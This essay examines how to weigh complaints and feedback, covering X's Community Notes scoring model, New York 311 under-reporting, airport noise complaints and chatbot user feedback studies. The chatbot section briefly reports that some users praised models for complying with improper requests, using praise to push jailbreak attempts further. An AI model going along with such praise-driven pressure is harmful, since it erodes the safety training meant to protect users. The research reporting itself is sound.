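The results also depend on the other assumptions. If users valued 20% of the random notifications, the same invented click rates would give a probability of 0.75, instead of 0.65, that a user valued a notification they clicked. And if people who reply in anger press the button on only 1% of unwanted notifications instead of 4%, the same data would imply that 28% of the notifications users replied to were unwanted, instead of 7%.

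Milli and colleagues tested only whether the results fitted their expectations, for instance that a like is stronger evidence than a click. This is weak support for the model, because they had revised it after an earlier version failed the same test. They recommend further checks, such as surveys asking users which posts they valued. They didn't use likes as the anchor because people sometimes like a post to bookmark it or to end a conversation. Similar research on why people press "See less often" would test the assumption the model depends on.

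### How Community Notes splits a rating

Community Notes began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes correcting or adding context to posts they consider misleading, so a note is a complaint about a post. Other volunteers rate the notes "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and a "not helpful" rating is a complaint about the note itself. X shows a note to everyone only if it scores well enough.

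At first, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", a rule that an organised group could exploit. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model that replaced it. It predicts the rating that user u will give note n, where "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the general tendency of raters to rate notes as helpful.
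- i_u is this rater's leniency.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness, after allowing for the other terms.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, each a position on a single line. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides.

The model has no data on anyone's politics. It places raters on the line according to how they rate, choosing all the values together to minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each μ, i_u and i_n, but only 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint, which favours explaining ratings by viewpoint where possible.

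X shows a note if i_n is at least 0.40 and labels it "not helpful" if i_n is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between stay hidden and are labelled "needs more ratings". *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the same formula, penalties and thresholds for the core model.

Suppose the raters fall into two camps, with f_u = 1 on the right and −1 on the left, and that μ + i_u is 0.4 for all of them. If those values stay fixed, the model's calculation for four notes comes out as follows:

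| "Helpful" ratings from the right | "Helpful" ratings from the left | i_n if the model ignored viewpoint | i_n in the actual model | f_n | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Needs more ratings |
| 4 of 4 | 0 of 16 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Needs more ratings |
| 18 of 18 | 0 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Needs more ratings |
| 10 of 10 | 63 of 90 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.15 | Shown |

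In the second row, 80% of the raters object, and a model that ignored viewpoints would label the note "not helpful". The actual model attributes the objections to the raters' politics and gives the note the same score it would get if the camps were equal in size. Another thousand objections from the left would hardly change that score. In the third row, the model attributes the praise to politics too, so a note that 90% of raters find helpful stays hidden. The last note appears even though 27 people on the left object, because the model in effect averages the two camps instead of counting each rater equally.

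The unequal penalties matter most when one side hasn't voted. If ten people on the right find a note helpful and nobody on the left has rated it, the ratings exceed the baseline by 0.6, which the model could attribute to helpfulness (i_n), viewpoint (f_n) or both. Because the penalty on helpfulness is heavier, i_n comes out at about 0.1 and f_n at about 0.5. The note gets the same score as if the left had rejected it. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that a note gets a high i_n only when people who usually vote differently both approve of it.

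The 2022 system ran this calculation twice. After the first run, it removed raters who had agreed with the provisional result on less than 66% of their early ratings, along with authors whose notes had done badly. This filter excluded about half of all raters. It removes careless and hostile raters, but also anyone who was often right when the consensus was wrong, whom Detective could have identified from the experts' verdicts. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the remaining raters all have equal influence once the model has accounted for ideology.

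### Better notes, mostly too late

Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes in surveys of Twitter users. In December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by this type of model were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the old 84% rule, the figure was 22%. The researchers had used that survey to choose the algorithm, so a second survey in April 2022 is a fairer test. In that survey, the reduction was 26%, and 64% of respondents considered the chosen notes helpful.

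The surveys measured what readers came to believe, not whether the notes were correct. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) cites some indirect evidence on accuracy. In earlier research, small, politically balanced crowds matched professional fact-checkers on contested political news. In a 2025 study, a link to an outside source more than doubled the odds that a rater would find a note helpful. Raters seem to reward evidence, though a misleading note can also have a link.

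Notes reduce the spread of posts. When Twitter showed notes to a random selection of users, those users were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts than users who didn't see the notes. A study of 237,180 posts and their reposts, published in May 2026 and reported in Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*, also found that notes slow a post's spread once they appear. But notes often appear too late to affect the early stage, when posts spread fastest.

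The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match* cites two estimates of the average delay for notes on X, 26 hours and 65.7 hours. Part of the delay is deliberate. In March 2025, X began holding every successful note for 30 minutes to collect more ratings, and for up to three hours if a separate model predicted that the note would lose its status. In November 2025, after criticism that notes were slow, X announced a trial of a new way to combine scores, according to a comment published by Meta's Oversight Board (2025).

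Most proposed notes never appear. The Decoder cites a study which found that X showed 8.3% of proposed notes, and that 87.7% of the notes proposed between January 2021 and January 2025 never got beyond "needs more ratings". In data from June 2026, Andreou and Sirivianos found that 10.85% of notes were shown, after leaving out those with fewer than five ratings. A low rate isn't a fault in itself, since many proposed notes may deserve to stay hidden. But a 2025 simulation study that Andreou and Sirivianos describe found that the algorithm suppresses a substantial share of helpful notes.

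### The system at X and at Meta

X now runs several versions of the model on different sets of ratings, including versions for particular topics and for countries where the programme is new. The live system also hides notes whose viewpoint score is too far from zero. Contributors can ask an AI system to write a note for them. X notifies people who liked, reposted or replied to a post that later received a note. In July 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, said X would start sending these people direct messages.

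Meta adopted X's algorithm in 2025, when it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. It therefore lost the fact-checkers' verdicts that Facebook had used to judge which users' flags to trust. Meta published about 900 notes in the first six months. Critics compare this with the roughly 35 million posts that Meta labelled in the European Union over a similar period with fact-checkers' help, though the first figure counts notes and the second counts labelled posts. In September 2025, Meta said it was publishing about 6% of proposed notes.

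The programme has grown since then. Meta now reports 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and says that over 200 million Americans saw one in July 2026 (Mündges, 2026, *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*). Mündges objects that these numbers don't show whether the notes work. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* that notes on Instagram covered only 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. After the American midterm elections in November, Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* that politicians had received notes, but some of them weren't fact-checks.

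Meta's *Community Notes* page lists 16 Latin American countries where people can sign up to test the system. Meta will keep using fact-checkers there until it is confident enough to launch fully. A note at Meta also has weaker consequences than a fact-checker's verdict had. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* that a note doesn't lead Meta to limit the post's earnings or show it to fewer people.

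### When only one side is right

Everyone on the right supports the first note in the table, and no one on the left does. The note may accurately correct a false post that people on the left would like to believe, or it may be misleading in a way that only the left has noticed. The ratings and the score are the same in both cases, and more ratings from the same two camps won't change the score. X hides the note either way, which is the right result only if the note is misleading.

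A correct note is a justified complaint about a post, but the rule ignores it when only one side agrees. Mündges (2026), who argues for the role of professional fact-checkers, says in *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation* that this lets partisans block correct notes. Some evidence suggests that this matters in practice. Andreou and Sirivianos report that a 2026 study of 13 countries by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the system moderates polarising content too little around elections.

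People can also use the rule deliberately to hide a note. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that X was showing under a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The account that posted the claim asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its "helpful" status. Investigators found at least 20 other such appeals by that Telegram channel and another. The viewpoint term can stop such a campaign from getting a note labelled "not helpful", but the campaign can still hide the note by turning just one camp against it.

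The last note in the table shows the opposite error. If the 27 people on the left who objected had found a real mistake in it, X would publish the note anyway. The notification model has a similar weakness because it applies the same probabilities to all users. If one group objects to posts by replying angrily and another by pressing "See less often", the model will estimate that the first group mostly values what it sees.

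The model can also miss a division between raters that has little to do with left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted it to 212.9 million ratings, giving each rater and note a position on two lines instead of one. The first line corresponded to left and right, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those least divisive on the second line and 11.7% of those most divisive on it.

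A model with one line can't record that raters at one end of the second line support such a note, so it scores the note as only weakly divisive and less helpful. Like the care home robot, it lacks a feature. Adding the second line showed who supported these notes but didn't raise their scores, so X would still have to decide whether that support was enough. Andreou and Sirivianos leave this open, since some of the notes may in fact be less helpful. Jahangir reports a related concern about other countries, where the line that best explains the ratings might reflect support for a football player more than any political division.

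Wojcik and colleagues, who designed the system, say they preferred leaving helpful notes hidden to showing poor ones, because poor ones would damage the community and its reputation. Besides accuracy, they wanted notes that inform people who aren't already inclined to agree. Survey respondents rated the new model's notes as more helpful than the old rule's, by about ten percentage points among Republicans and three among Democrats. Showing a correct note that one side dismisses as partisan may do little good, but the surveys don't establish this, because they tested notes that had scored fairly well.

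X has since added a safeguard against mistakes in notes. Raters can mark a note "incorrect". According to X's documentation (2025), if that mark is "surprisingly popular" among raters whom the model expected not to use it, the note needs a higher score to appear, and X may block it entirely. An objection therefore counts for more when it comes from people who usually approve of such notes. The safeguard helps only when a mistake is plain enough for those people to notice.

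Mündges proposes that fact-checkers verify notes, so that urgent ones could skip the vote. Their verdicts would also show how often one-sided objections are right, which ratings alone can't show. Birdwatch's designers wanted a system that didn't depend on a single source of truth, and they cite a survey in which about 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers favoured one side. Many raters may therefore reject the fact-checkers' verdicts on their objections.

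## City and airport complaints: who reports and who stays silent

New York's 311 service takes over 3 million reports of non-emergency problems a year, and city agencies use them to decide where to send inspectors. A resident who walks past a hanging branch without reporting it leaves no record, unlike raters who disagree about a community note, since both sides leave ratings. A district with few reports may therefore have few problems, or few people who report them. Discounting people who complain too readily doesn't help with this, because the city also has to allow for people who don't complain at all.

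Earlier researchers looked for an outside measure of how many faults there were. In *Equity in 311 Reporting*, Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg (2017) found that the tendency to complain varied with residents' characteristics, but without a true record of conditions, it was hard to tell whether a building was in worse condition or its residents complained more readily. In *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, Agostini, Pierson and Garg make the general point that nobody can distinguish an unreported event from one that didn't happen without further assumptions.

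### What duplicate reports reveal

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, inferred reporting behaviour from repeat reports of the same incident. Several people often report the same fallen tree, and cities commonly log which reports refer to the same incident. Because the first report establishes that the incident exists, any later ones show how readily people in that area report it.

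The method has four steps:

1. Start a clock at the first report of each incident, without counting that report.
2. Stop it when an inspector or work crew arrives, or after a fixed limit (100 days in the main analysis).
3. Add up the duplicates for all incidents of the same type and divide by the total time on the clocks. The result is the reporting rate, λ.
4. Take 1/λ as the average time between an incident's occurrence and its first report.

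The last step assumes that reports follow a Poisson process, meaning that people report independently and at a steady average rate. The wait for the first report then has the same probability distribution as the wait for the next one.

Suppose residents report 80 hanging branches in a year in each of two districts, North and South. An inspector always arrives five days after the first report of a branch, and neighbours clear away any branch that nobody has reported within ten days.

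| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Branches reported | 80 | 80 |
| Total time on the clocks | 400 days | 400 days |
| Duplicate reports | 80 | 20 |
| Reporting rate λ, per branch per day | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Average wait for a first report | 5 days | 20 days |
| Share of branches reported within ten days, 1 − exp(−10λ) | 86% | 39% |
| Estimated number of branches | 93 | 203 |

A city that counted reported branches would treat the districts alike, although South has more than twice as many branches. The last two rows depend on how long an unreported branch stays in place, but the reporting rate and the average wait don't.

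The estimate depends on when the city starts and stops counting reports. If the city counted first reports too, it would estimate rates of 0.4 and 0.25, and a fourfold difference would appear to be only 1.6-fold. If it stopped counting just before each incident's second report, it would find no duplicates anywhere. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is sound if the starting time depends on the reporting rate only through the first report, and the stopping time only through the reports received so far. Inspectors can therefore go sooner to incidents with more reports without invalidating the estimate.

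The rates also show how to interpret silence. If a street has a 20% chance of a hanging branch and nobody makes false reports, a week without a report lowers that chance to 6% in North but only to 15% in South.

### Street trees in New York

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees that New Yorkers made between June 2017 and June 2020. After removing uninspected requests and repeat calls by the same person, they had 81,638 incidents. They estimated how the reporting rate varied with the type of problem, the inspector's assessment of the tree and the location:

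| Type of incident | Average reporting delay in Manhattan | Average reporting delay in Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or pavement problem, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

The differences were larger between smaller areas. People in parts of downtown Manhattan reported problems three times as fast as people in parts of Queens. Reporting tended to be faster in areas with denser populations, higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents. The researchers also found large differences between areas in Chicago, where they analysed about 949,000 requests, but some of the demographic patterns differed.

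Raw counts would have been a misleading measure of reporting rates, because areas that reported faster had, if anything, slightly fewer reported incidents per tree. Duplicate counts would also have been misleading without an adjustment for time. Brooklyn had 1.67 reports per incident and Manhattan 1.12, but Brooklyn's incidents waited longer for an inspector, which left more time for duplicates. After adjusting for waiting time, repeat callers and type of incident, the model estimates that Manhattan's reporting rate was more than twice Brooklyn's.

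Liu and colleagues checked their estimates of reporting delay against storm damage, because the date of a storm shows roughly when the damage happened. Tropical Storm Isaias reached New York on 4 August 2020, and the parks department received 15,266 requests that day, compared with the usual 200 or so. The researchers sorted the storm's incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay. Across these groups, the average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88. For single incidents the correlation was only 0.20, partly because chance has a large effect on any one delay. The estimates are therefore better suited to comparing districts than to working out when a particular branch fell.

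The method needs independent witnesses, so it works for potholes but not for bed bugs in a flat, where the people affected are likely to talk to each other. It also relies on duplicate reports, which New York records only for the 63% of requests it inspects. To fit the many incidents with no duplicates, the model assumes that about two-thirds of incidents could receive only one report, perhaps because an official had marked the spot. For those incidents it has to use the reporting rate from the other third.

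Differences in visibility that the data don't record are harder to correct. Suppose half of a district's hanging branches are over a busy street and half are in an alley that nobody uses. All the reports and duplicates come from the street, so the estimated rate describes only the street, and the calculation leaves out the alley's branches.

Scheduled inspections can find such branches. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a model that learns from both New York's inspection ratings and residents' reports. For rats, the model uses only the inspections that the city carries out block by block. It excludes those triggered by 311 reports, which would have the same bias as the reports. Detective's fact-checkers had a similar problem, because flags determined which stories they checked.

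### What the city did with the estimates

Liu and colleagues estimated that the highest-risk tree incidents took a median of about 2 days to resolve in Manhattan and 14 in Queens, counting from when they occurred. They reported that, in response, the parks department was considering ranking incidents by their estimated time of occurrence instead of the time of the first report, giving slow-reporting areas more inspectors, or inspecting those areas without waiting for reports.

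Two of the researchers, Liu and Garg, then worked with the department on how to allocate its inspectors. In *Redesigning Service Level Agreements* (2024), they simulated different ways of dividing inspectors between boroughs and types of incident, and penalised each policy for delays and for requests that nobody inspected. On data from 2022, a policy chosen to balance efficiency and fairness cut the total penalty by about a third and the gap between boroughs by half. But the simulation measures delays only from when somebody reports an incident. Liu and Garg say that the city could add reporting delays if it wanted to equalise the whole time from occurrence to response.

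The department went further with new street trees and stopped accepting requests through 311 in late 2024. According to Streetsblog NYC's *Arboricide! City Quietly Axes Street Tree Requests* (2025), the department had a backlog of more than 42,000 requests, and a senior official told the city council that the old system was "really just serving communities who know how to request trees". The department now works through about 400 zones, starting with hot neighbourhoods with few trees. This helps people who never asked, but council members objected that some areas will wait nine years. The department also loses what residents know about particular empty tree pits, which it could have kept using alongside other information.

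Automated sorting of complaints can build in the same bias. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), which proposes such a system for New York, measures fairness by the share of received complaints that are escalated. The paper acknowledges that this measure carries over any differences in reporting unless somebody corrects them first. If the city escalated half of the reported branches in both North and South, the measure would show equal treatment, even though the city would have escalated 43% of all the branches in North and 20% in South.

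### A few households with thousands of complaints

Airports already have records of the flights, so they mainly need complaints to learn how many people mind the noise. But a handful of people often make most of the complaints. The Metropolitan Airports Commission's *2025 Annual MSP Complaint Data Report* (2026) lists 182,657 complaints about Minneapolis–St Paul from 1,195 households. Ten of those households filed 46% of the complaints, an average of about 23 a day each.

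Other airports report similar concentrations. At Dublin, one person made 7,535 complaints in August 2024, and the airport's operator attributed nine in ten of that year's 70,939 complaints to serial complainants, according to McCárthaigh's *One person submitted over 7,000 Dublin Airport noise complaints in one month* (2025). In the United States, 83 people made 74% of the 11,809 complaints about fixed-wing aircraft in 2024, according to *Responding to the Nation's Aviation Noise Concerns* by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which controls American airspace. The FAA's most recent count, for the first quarter of 2026, is 5,235 complaints from 1,856 people. Concentration varies, however. Brussels Airport received 37,188 complaints from 3,909 people in 2024, an average of fewer than ten each, according to The Brussels Times' *Brussels Airport under fire as noise complaints skyrocket*.

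Because so few people make the complaints, a change in one person's habits can look like a change in the noise. Australia's Aircraft Noise Ombudsman received 16,649 complaints between July and September 2025, of which one person made 14,598, according to its *Quarterly Reports*. By April to June 2026 the total had fallen to 331. An agency trying to minimise complaints would count this as a 98% improvement, but the number the ombudsman classed as "actionable" had only fallen from 59 to 57.

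The Minneapolis figures show that counting households can give the opposite result from counting complaints:

| City | Households complaining, 2024 | Households complaining, 2025 | Complaints, 2024 | Complaints, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Valley | 100 | 45 | 9,611 | 16,370 |
| Saint Louis Park | 33 | 37 | 54,941 | 1,943 |
| Saint Paul | 47 | 197 | – | under 1,943 |

The number of households complaining in Saint Paul quadrupled, which a new source of noise might explain. But the city wasn't among the ten with the most complaints in 2025, so an airport that ranked cities by complaints could easily have overlooked the increase.

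### Why someone complains every day

A heavy complainer's later complaints may add little to her first. Liu and colleagues removed repeat calls by the same person because only a duplicate from someone else is independent evidence. Repeat complaints can still show which flights bother the person. Newsday reports that consultants in East Hampton, New York, used times and locations to link complaints to flights, and found an average of 1.12 complaints per daytime flight and 3.42 per flight late at night or early in the morning. These averages help an airport decide when to restrict flights, even if they show little about how many people the flights disturb.

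She may instead be unusually sensitive to noise. If so, her distress is real, and her complaints are good evidence of it but weak evidence about her neighbours.

A person who complains may be unusually exposed to noise. In October 2025, federal authorities stopped planes from flying over Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's club in Palm Beach, which moved flights onto narrow paths over other neighbourhoods. Shore (2026), in *Noise complaints to Palm Beach County airport skyrocket after Mar-a-Lago flight restrictions*, reports that the airport received 58 complaints in the first ten months of the year and 622 in less than three months afterwards. Official noise maps can miss this kind of exposure. Brenner, in *Comparison of methods for evaluating impacts of aviation noise on communities*, notes that many complaints come from outside the area that American regulations treat as significantly exposed,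 defined by an average noise level of 65 decibels. Precise navigation has concentrated flights over some of these places.

The complaint log alone can't separate these readings, but other data could:

| Reading | Flight tracks and a noise monitor at her house | Survey of neighbours with the same noise |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats add little | She complains at much the same rate however many planes pass or how loud they are | Shows whether her first complaint spoke for others |
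| Unusual sensitivity | Her complaints follow the noise, but her house gets no more of it than most | Most of them mind it much less |
| Unusual exposure | Her house gets more flights, or louder ones, than most | Many of them mind it too, even if they never complained |

Wang's *An Analysis on Aircraft Overflight Noise Distribution on Airport Adjacent Communities* used recorded flight tracks to model noise around 22 American airports and compared it with complaints where these were available. Surveys are more expensive than using flight data, but without them an airport can't tell whether neighbours who don't complain are content. Even a sudden rise in complaints after a route change needs careful interpretation. Palm Beach residents also formed a campaign group, and campaigns can encourage people to complain about noise they would otherwise have put up with.

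### The complaint as a claim to an answer

A complaint to a public body is also a request for a response, and giving it a low statistical weight doesn't answer it. An airport may learn nothing new from a resident's thousandth complaint, but she may still be entitled to know why planes fly over her house and whether anyone plans to change this. Any duty to answer her comes from her relationship with the authority, so it doesn't depend on how much the authority learns from her complaint.

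One reply is that an agency can use the weights to decide where to send money and inspectors and still answer every complaint. The FAA partly separates these two tasks. According to the FAA's *ANCIR Service Portal*, the agency's noise ombudsman looks for patterns in complaints and doesn't usually resolve individual ones. The FAA's policy (2022) promises a timely response, but only one to each person for the same general complaint, meaning one that would get the same reply. The FAA also refuses complaints from third-party automated apps and devices. Answering each grievance once is a reasonable way to handle someone who files more than 150 complaints a day, as the Australian complainant did. But the agency decides what counts as the same complaint, and it may treat a resident's second letter as a repeat even if the flights over her home have doubled since her first.

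The reply is harder to apply when people are asking for the scarce resource itself. New York publicly promises to respond to reports of illegal tree damage within eight days, but Liu and Garg found that the department missed many such deadlines and never inspected some incidents. Requests also came in faster than its inspectors could handle, so no way of weighting reports would have given everyone an inspection. The city could still tell each person whether an inspector will come, roughly when, and how to object if the report has been misunderstood. When it stopped taking requests for new trees, it closed nearly two dozen from one resident, some dating from 2019, with a notice that it no longer accepted such requests.

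Whether complaints get answered also affects the quality of later evidence. *West Mesa neighborhood plagued by airplane noise* (McDowell, 2026) describes an Arizona neighbourhood that has near-constant aircraft noise while the FAA delays decisions on new flight paths. If residents in such a place give up on getting a response, complaints will fall even though the noise hasn't, and anyone who still expects them to complain will mistake their silence for satisfaction.

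## Complaints that users make to chatbots

Users who dislike a chatbot's answer can say so in their next message, and they often explain what was wrong. Cursor already tracks how often programmers send dissatisfied messages to its model. To learn from such messages, a company needs software that recognises them and a way to decide which ones to act on.

### What the chat logs contain

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looks for feedback in two public collections of conversations. LMSYS comes from a website where visitors compare anonymous models, so many of them are testing the models. WildChat is closer to everyday use, and comes from a service that offered free access to GPT models in return for the logs. The paper counts praise and four kinds of complaint: the user rephrases her request, says the answer is wrong, says how to correct it, or asks for something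 it left out. The last kind can be as mild as asking for a label on a chart.

Researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. Feedback appeared in 43 of the 74 second messages from LMSYS, where they dropped one faulty conversation, and in 30 of the 34 from WildChat. From the fifth message on, 109 of 111 messages contained feedback. Praise was rare, perhaps because satisfied people tend to leave.

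These shares don't show how common complaints are overall, because the LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study that had already found feedback in them. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger set, WildFeedback, in which GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in 12% of 88,920 WildChat conversations and satisfaction in 5%.

Software still recognises complaints unreliably. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to find user feedback in conversations. On short excerpts it was right 81% of the time, about twice its accuracy with an earlier prompt. On whole conversations it was right only 42% of the time, whereas labelling every message as feedback would have been right 67% of the time. It flagged 36% of the messages that contained feedback and 47% of those that didn't, so a flag made it slightly less likely that a message contained feedback (a likelihood ratio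 of 0.77).

The published scores are not quite consistent. The same detector reportedly scored 55% at sorting messages into praise, complaint and neither. Any correct answer to that question is also correct for the simpler one, so its score on the simpler one should be at least as high. Even on the more favourable figures, only 30% of the messages it labelled as complaints were complaints.

### Refusals and praise for bad behaviour

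Liu and colleagues used this detector to collect larger samples and checked whether complaints came mainly from people whose requests the model had refused. Refusals made up about 2.5% of answers in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and the share was much the same whether the user's next message was a complaint, praise or a random one. The researchers conclude that people mostly complain about unsatisfying answers.

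Since refusals were rare, they can't account for many complaints. But the data are too weak to show that a refusal is no more annoying than any other answer. Suppose refusals really made up 5% of the answers people complained about and 2.5% of the rest. If only 30% of the detected complaints were real, refusals would make up about 3.3% of the answers with a detected complaint, which is close enough to 2.5% to be mistaken for no difference.

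Praise had problems too. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and the researchers who read them found users praising the model for not refusing improper requests. In LMSYS, many of these users were attempting a jailbreak (trying to get round the model's safety training) and used praise to encourage the model to go further. The LMSYS requests that led to praise also scored lowest for quality, at 0.18 compared with 0.31 for random requests. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise scored slightly above random ones, so praise there may more often have rewarded a good answer.

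### Training on what users say was wrong

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint could improve a model. They gave GPT-4o-mini the original request, the disappointing answer and the complaint, and asked it for a better answer. They trained two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to give answers like these to the original requests. As a comparison, they trained the same models on answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to randomly chosen requests, with no complaint. Each training set had 20,000 conversations.

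The test used MTBench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and 500 longer, harder requests from real users, taken from WildBench. GPT-4 graded the answers.

| Source of conversations and model trained | MTBench, random requests | MTBench, complaints | WildBench, random requests | WildBench, complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.37 | 6.68 | 28.9 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 6.02 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
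| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.19 | 6.86 | 28.7 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.96 | 6.32 | 56.2 | 31.8 |

Training on complaints gave better results in three of the four MTBench comparisons and worse results in all four WildBench comparisons. The content of the complaints seems to have caused most of the harm on WildBench. When GPT-4o-mini answered the requests that had drawn complaints without seeing the complaints themselves, three of the four WildBench scores were within a point of those for random requests, and the fourth was 4.5 points lower.

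Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that training a model to guess at unspoken wishes makes it follow clear instructions less closely. The method does encourage such guessing. Suppose someone asks for a dinner recipe, gets one with chicken and replies that she is vegetarian. Her complaint is good evidence about what she wants, but training on the improved answer teaches the model to give a vegetarian recipe to anyone who asks for dinner, and her complaint is only weak evidence about what they want.

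The researchers also tried KTO, an algorithm that makes praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely without using what the user said. KTO lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS feedback and to 24.3 with WildChat feedback. Mistral improved with WildChat feedback, but far less than when it learned from GPT-4o-mini's answers.

### DRIFT's gains from dissatisfaction

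Wang and colleagues report better results on WildBench with a method that also starts from complaints. They first trained a model on 491 cases in which a user complained about one answer and was satisfied with the next. They then repeated these steps:

1. Take a conversation in which the user complained, and keep the answer she disliked as the rejected one.
2. Show the current model the conversation, including the complaint, tell it to improve and use its new answer as the preferred one.
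3. Train the model to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

The DRIFT paper compares its method with two other ways of choosing pairs of preferred and rejected answers. SPIN uses an answer that satisfied a user as the preferred one and the model's own answer as the rejected one. IterDPO takes both answers from the current model, but includes the complaint only when generating the preferred one. The table gives WildBench scores for two sizes of Qwen2.5 after two rounds on about 4,000 examples.

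| Method | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | – | 48.7 | 55.1 |
| SPIN | One that satisfied a user | The model's own | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| IterDPO | The model's own, with the complaint | The model's own, without it | 48.9 | 56.6 |
| DRIFT | The model's own, with the complaint | The one the user disliked | 51.1 | 57.6 |

With all 11,000 or so complaints, DRIFT reached 51.7 and 58.3, while IterDPO fell below the untrained model. Wang and colleagues explain that when a model learns from two of its own answers, the answers grow alike and the training signal fades, whereas an answer from an old log stays different. Their proof that DRIFT's signal doesn't vanish assumes that a certain share of the new answers are better than the rejected ones.

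The gains on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval2, are less impressive. The 14B model's win rate against a reference model rose from 36.7% to 45.3%. But its WildBench answers were also 22% longer, and after AlpacaEval2's adjustment for length, the win rate rose only from 43.6% to 44.9%. The first stage alone, with 491 examples, had reached 45.8%.

These results conflict less with the earlier study than they seem to. Wang and colleagues compared DRIFT with the untrained model and with other methods of self-training, whereas Liu and colleagues compared complaints with random conversations. Mistral's WildBench score also rose when it trained on complaints, from −19.0 to 41.5 with the LMSYS data, although it rose further without them.

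The two methods also use complaints differently. DRIFT uses a complaint mainly to identify an answer to move away from. When the researchers withheld the complaint from the 7B model while it generated new answers, the WildBench score after two rounds was 51.0, compared with 51.7 when the complaint was included. Both studies therefore suggest that the content of users' complaints adds little on WildBench and may do harm.

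DRIFT's results don't establish that the complaints were needed. Its gains were about as large with UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored the answers and no user complained. The disliked answers in WildFeedback came from older GPT models, and Qwen2.5 might improve by learning to avoid almost any of those models' answers. Wang and colleagues could test this by replacing the disliked answers with randomly chosen ones from the same logs, but none of their comparisons did so.

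### How often the feedback is wrong

Neither study estimates how likely a complaint is to be mistaken. *CleanRM*, published in October 2026, estimates both the probability μ that a good answer gets negative feedback and the probability ν that a bad answer gets positive feedback. These error rates can vary from answer to answer. Nearly everyone will mark down an answer that ignores a clear instruction, but people may disagree about whether an upset user needs practical advice or sympathy. CleanRM learns how reliable feedback is on each kind of answer, whereas Detective, the algorithm for news flags, learned how reliable each person was.

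The feedback alone generally can't reveal these rates. Suppose 39% of the answers to some kind of question get a thumbs-down. Perhaps 39% are bad and users never make mistakes. Or 20% may be bad, with users marking down 95% of those and a quarter of the good ones, which also gives 39% (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.25). Or users may mark down 39% of answers whatever their quality, in which case a thumbs-down carries no information about quality.

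An expert could settle this by checking some of the answers. If she finds that 20 out of 100 are bad, and that users marked down 19 of those and 20 of the 80 good ones, then μ is 0.25 and ν is 0.05. A thumbs-down has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.25, or 3.8. CleanRM's correction replaces each piece of feedback r, which is 1 for positive and 0 for negative, with

(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

A thumbs-up becomes 0.95/0.7 = 1.36 and a thumbs-down becomes −0.05/0.7 = −0.07. A single corrected value makes little sense as a probability, but the averages are right. Good answers average 0.75 × 1.36 − 0.25 × 0.07 = 1, and bad ones average 0. The correction requires μ + ν to be below 1, which means that a thumbs-down must have a likelihood ratio above 1, so it must be more likely for a bad answer than for a good one. CleanRM therefore assumes that this holds for every kind of answer.

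Few answers have an expert's label, so CleanRM estimates the rates for the others from similar answers:

1. A neural network guesses μ and ν for every answer, and the program uses these guesses to correct the feedback.
2. The program matches the corrected answers to the expert-labelled ones at the lowest total cost, where a match costs more if the two answers differ in meaning or in label.
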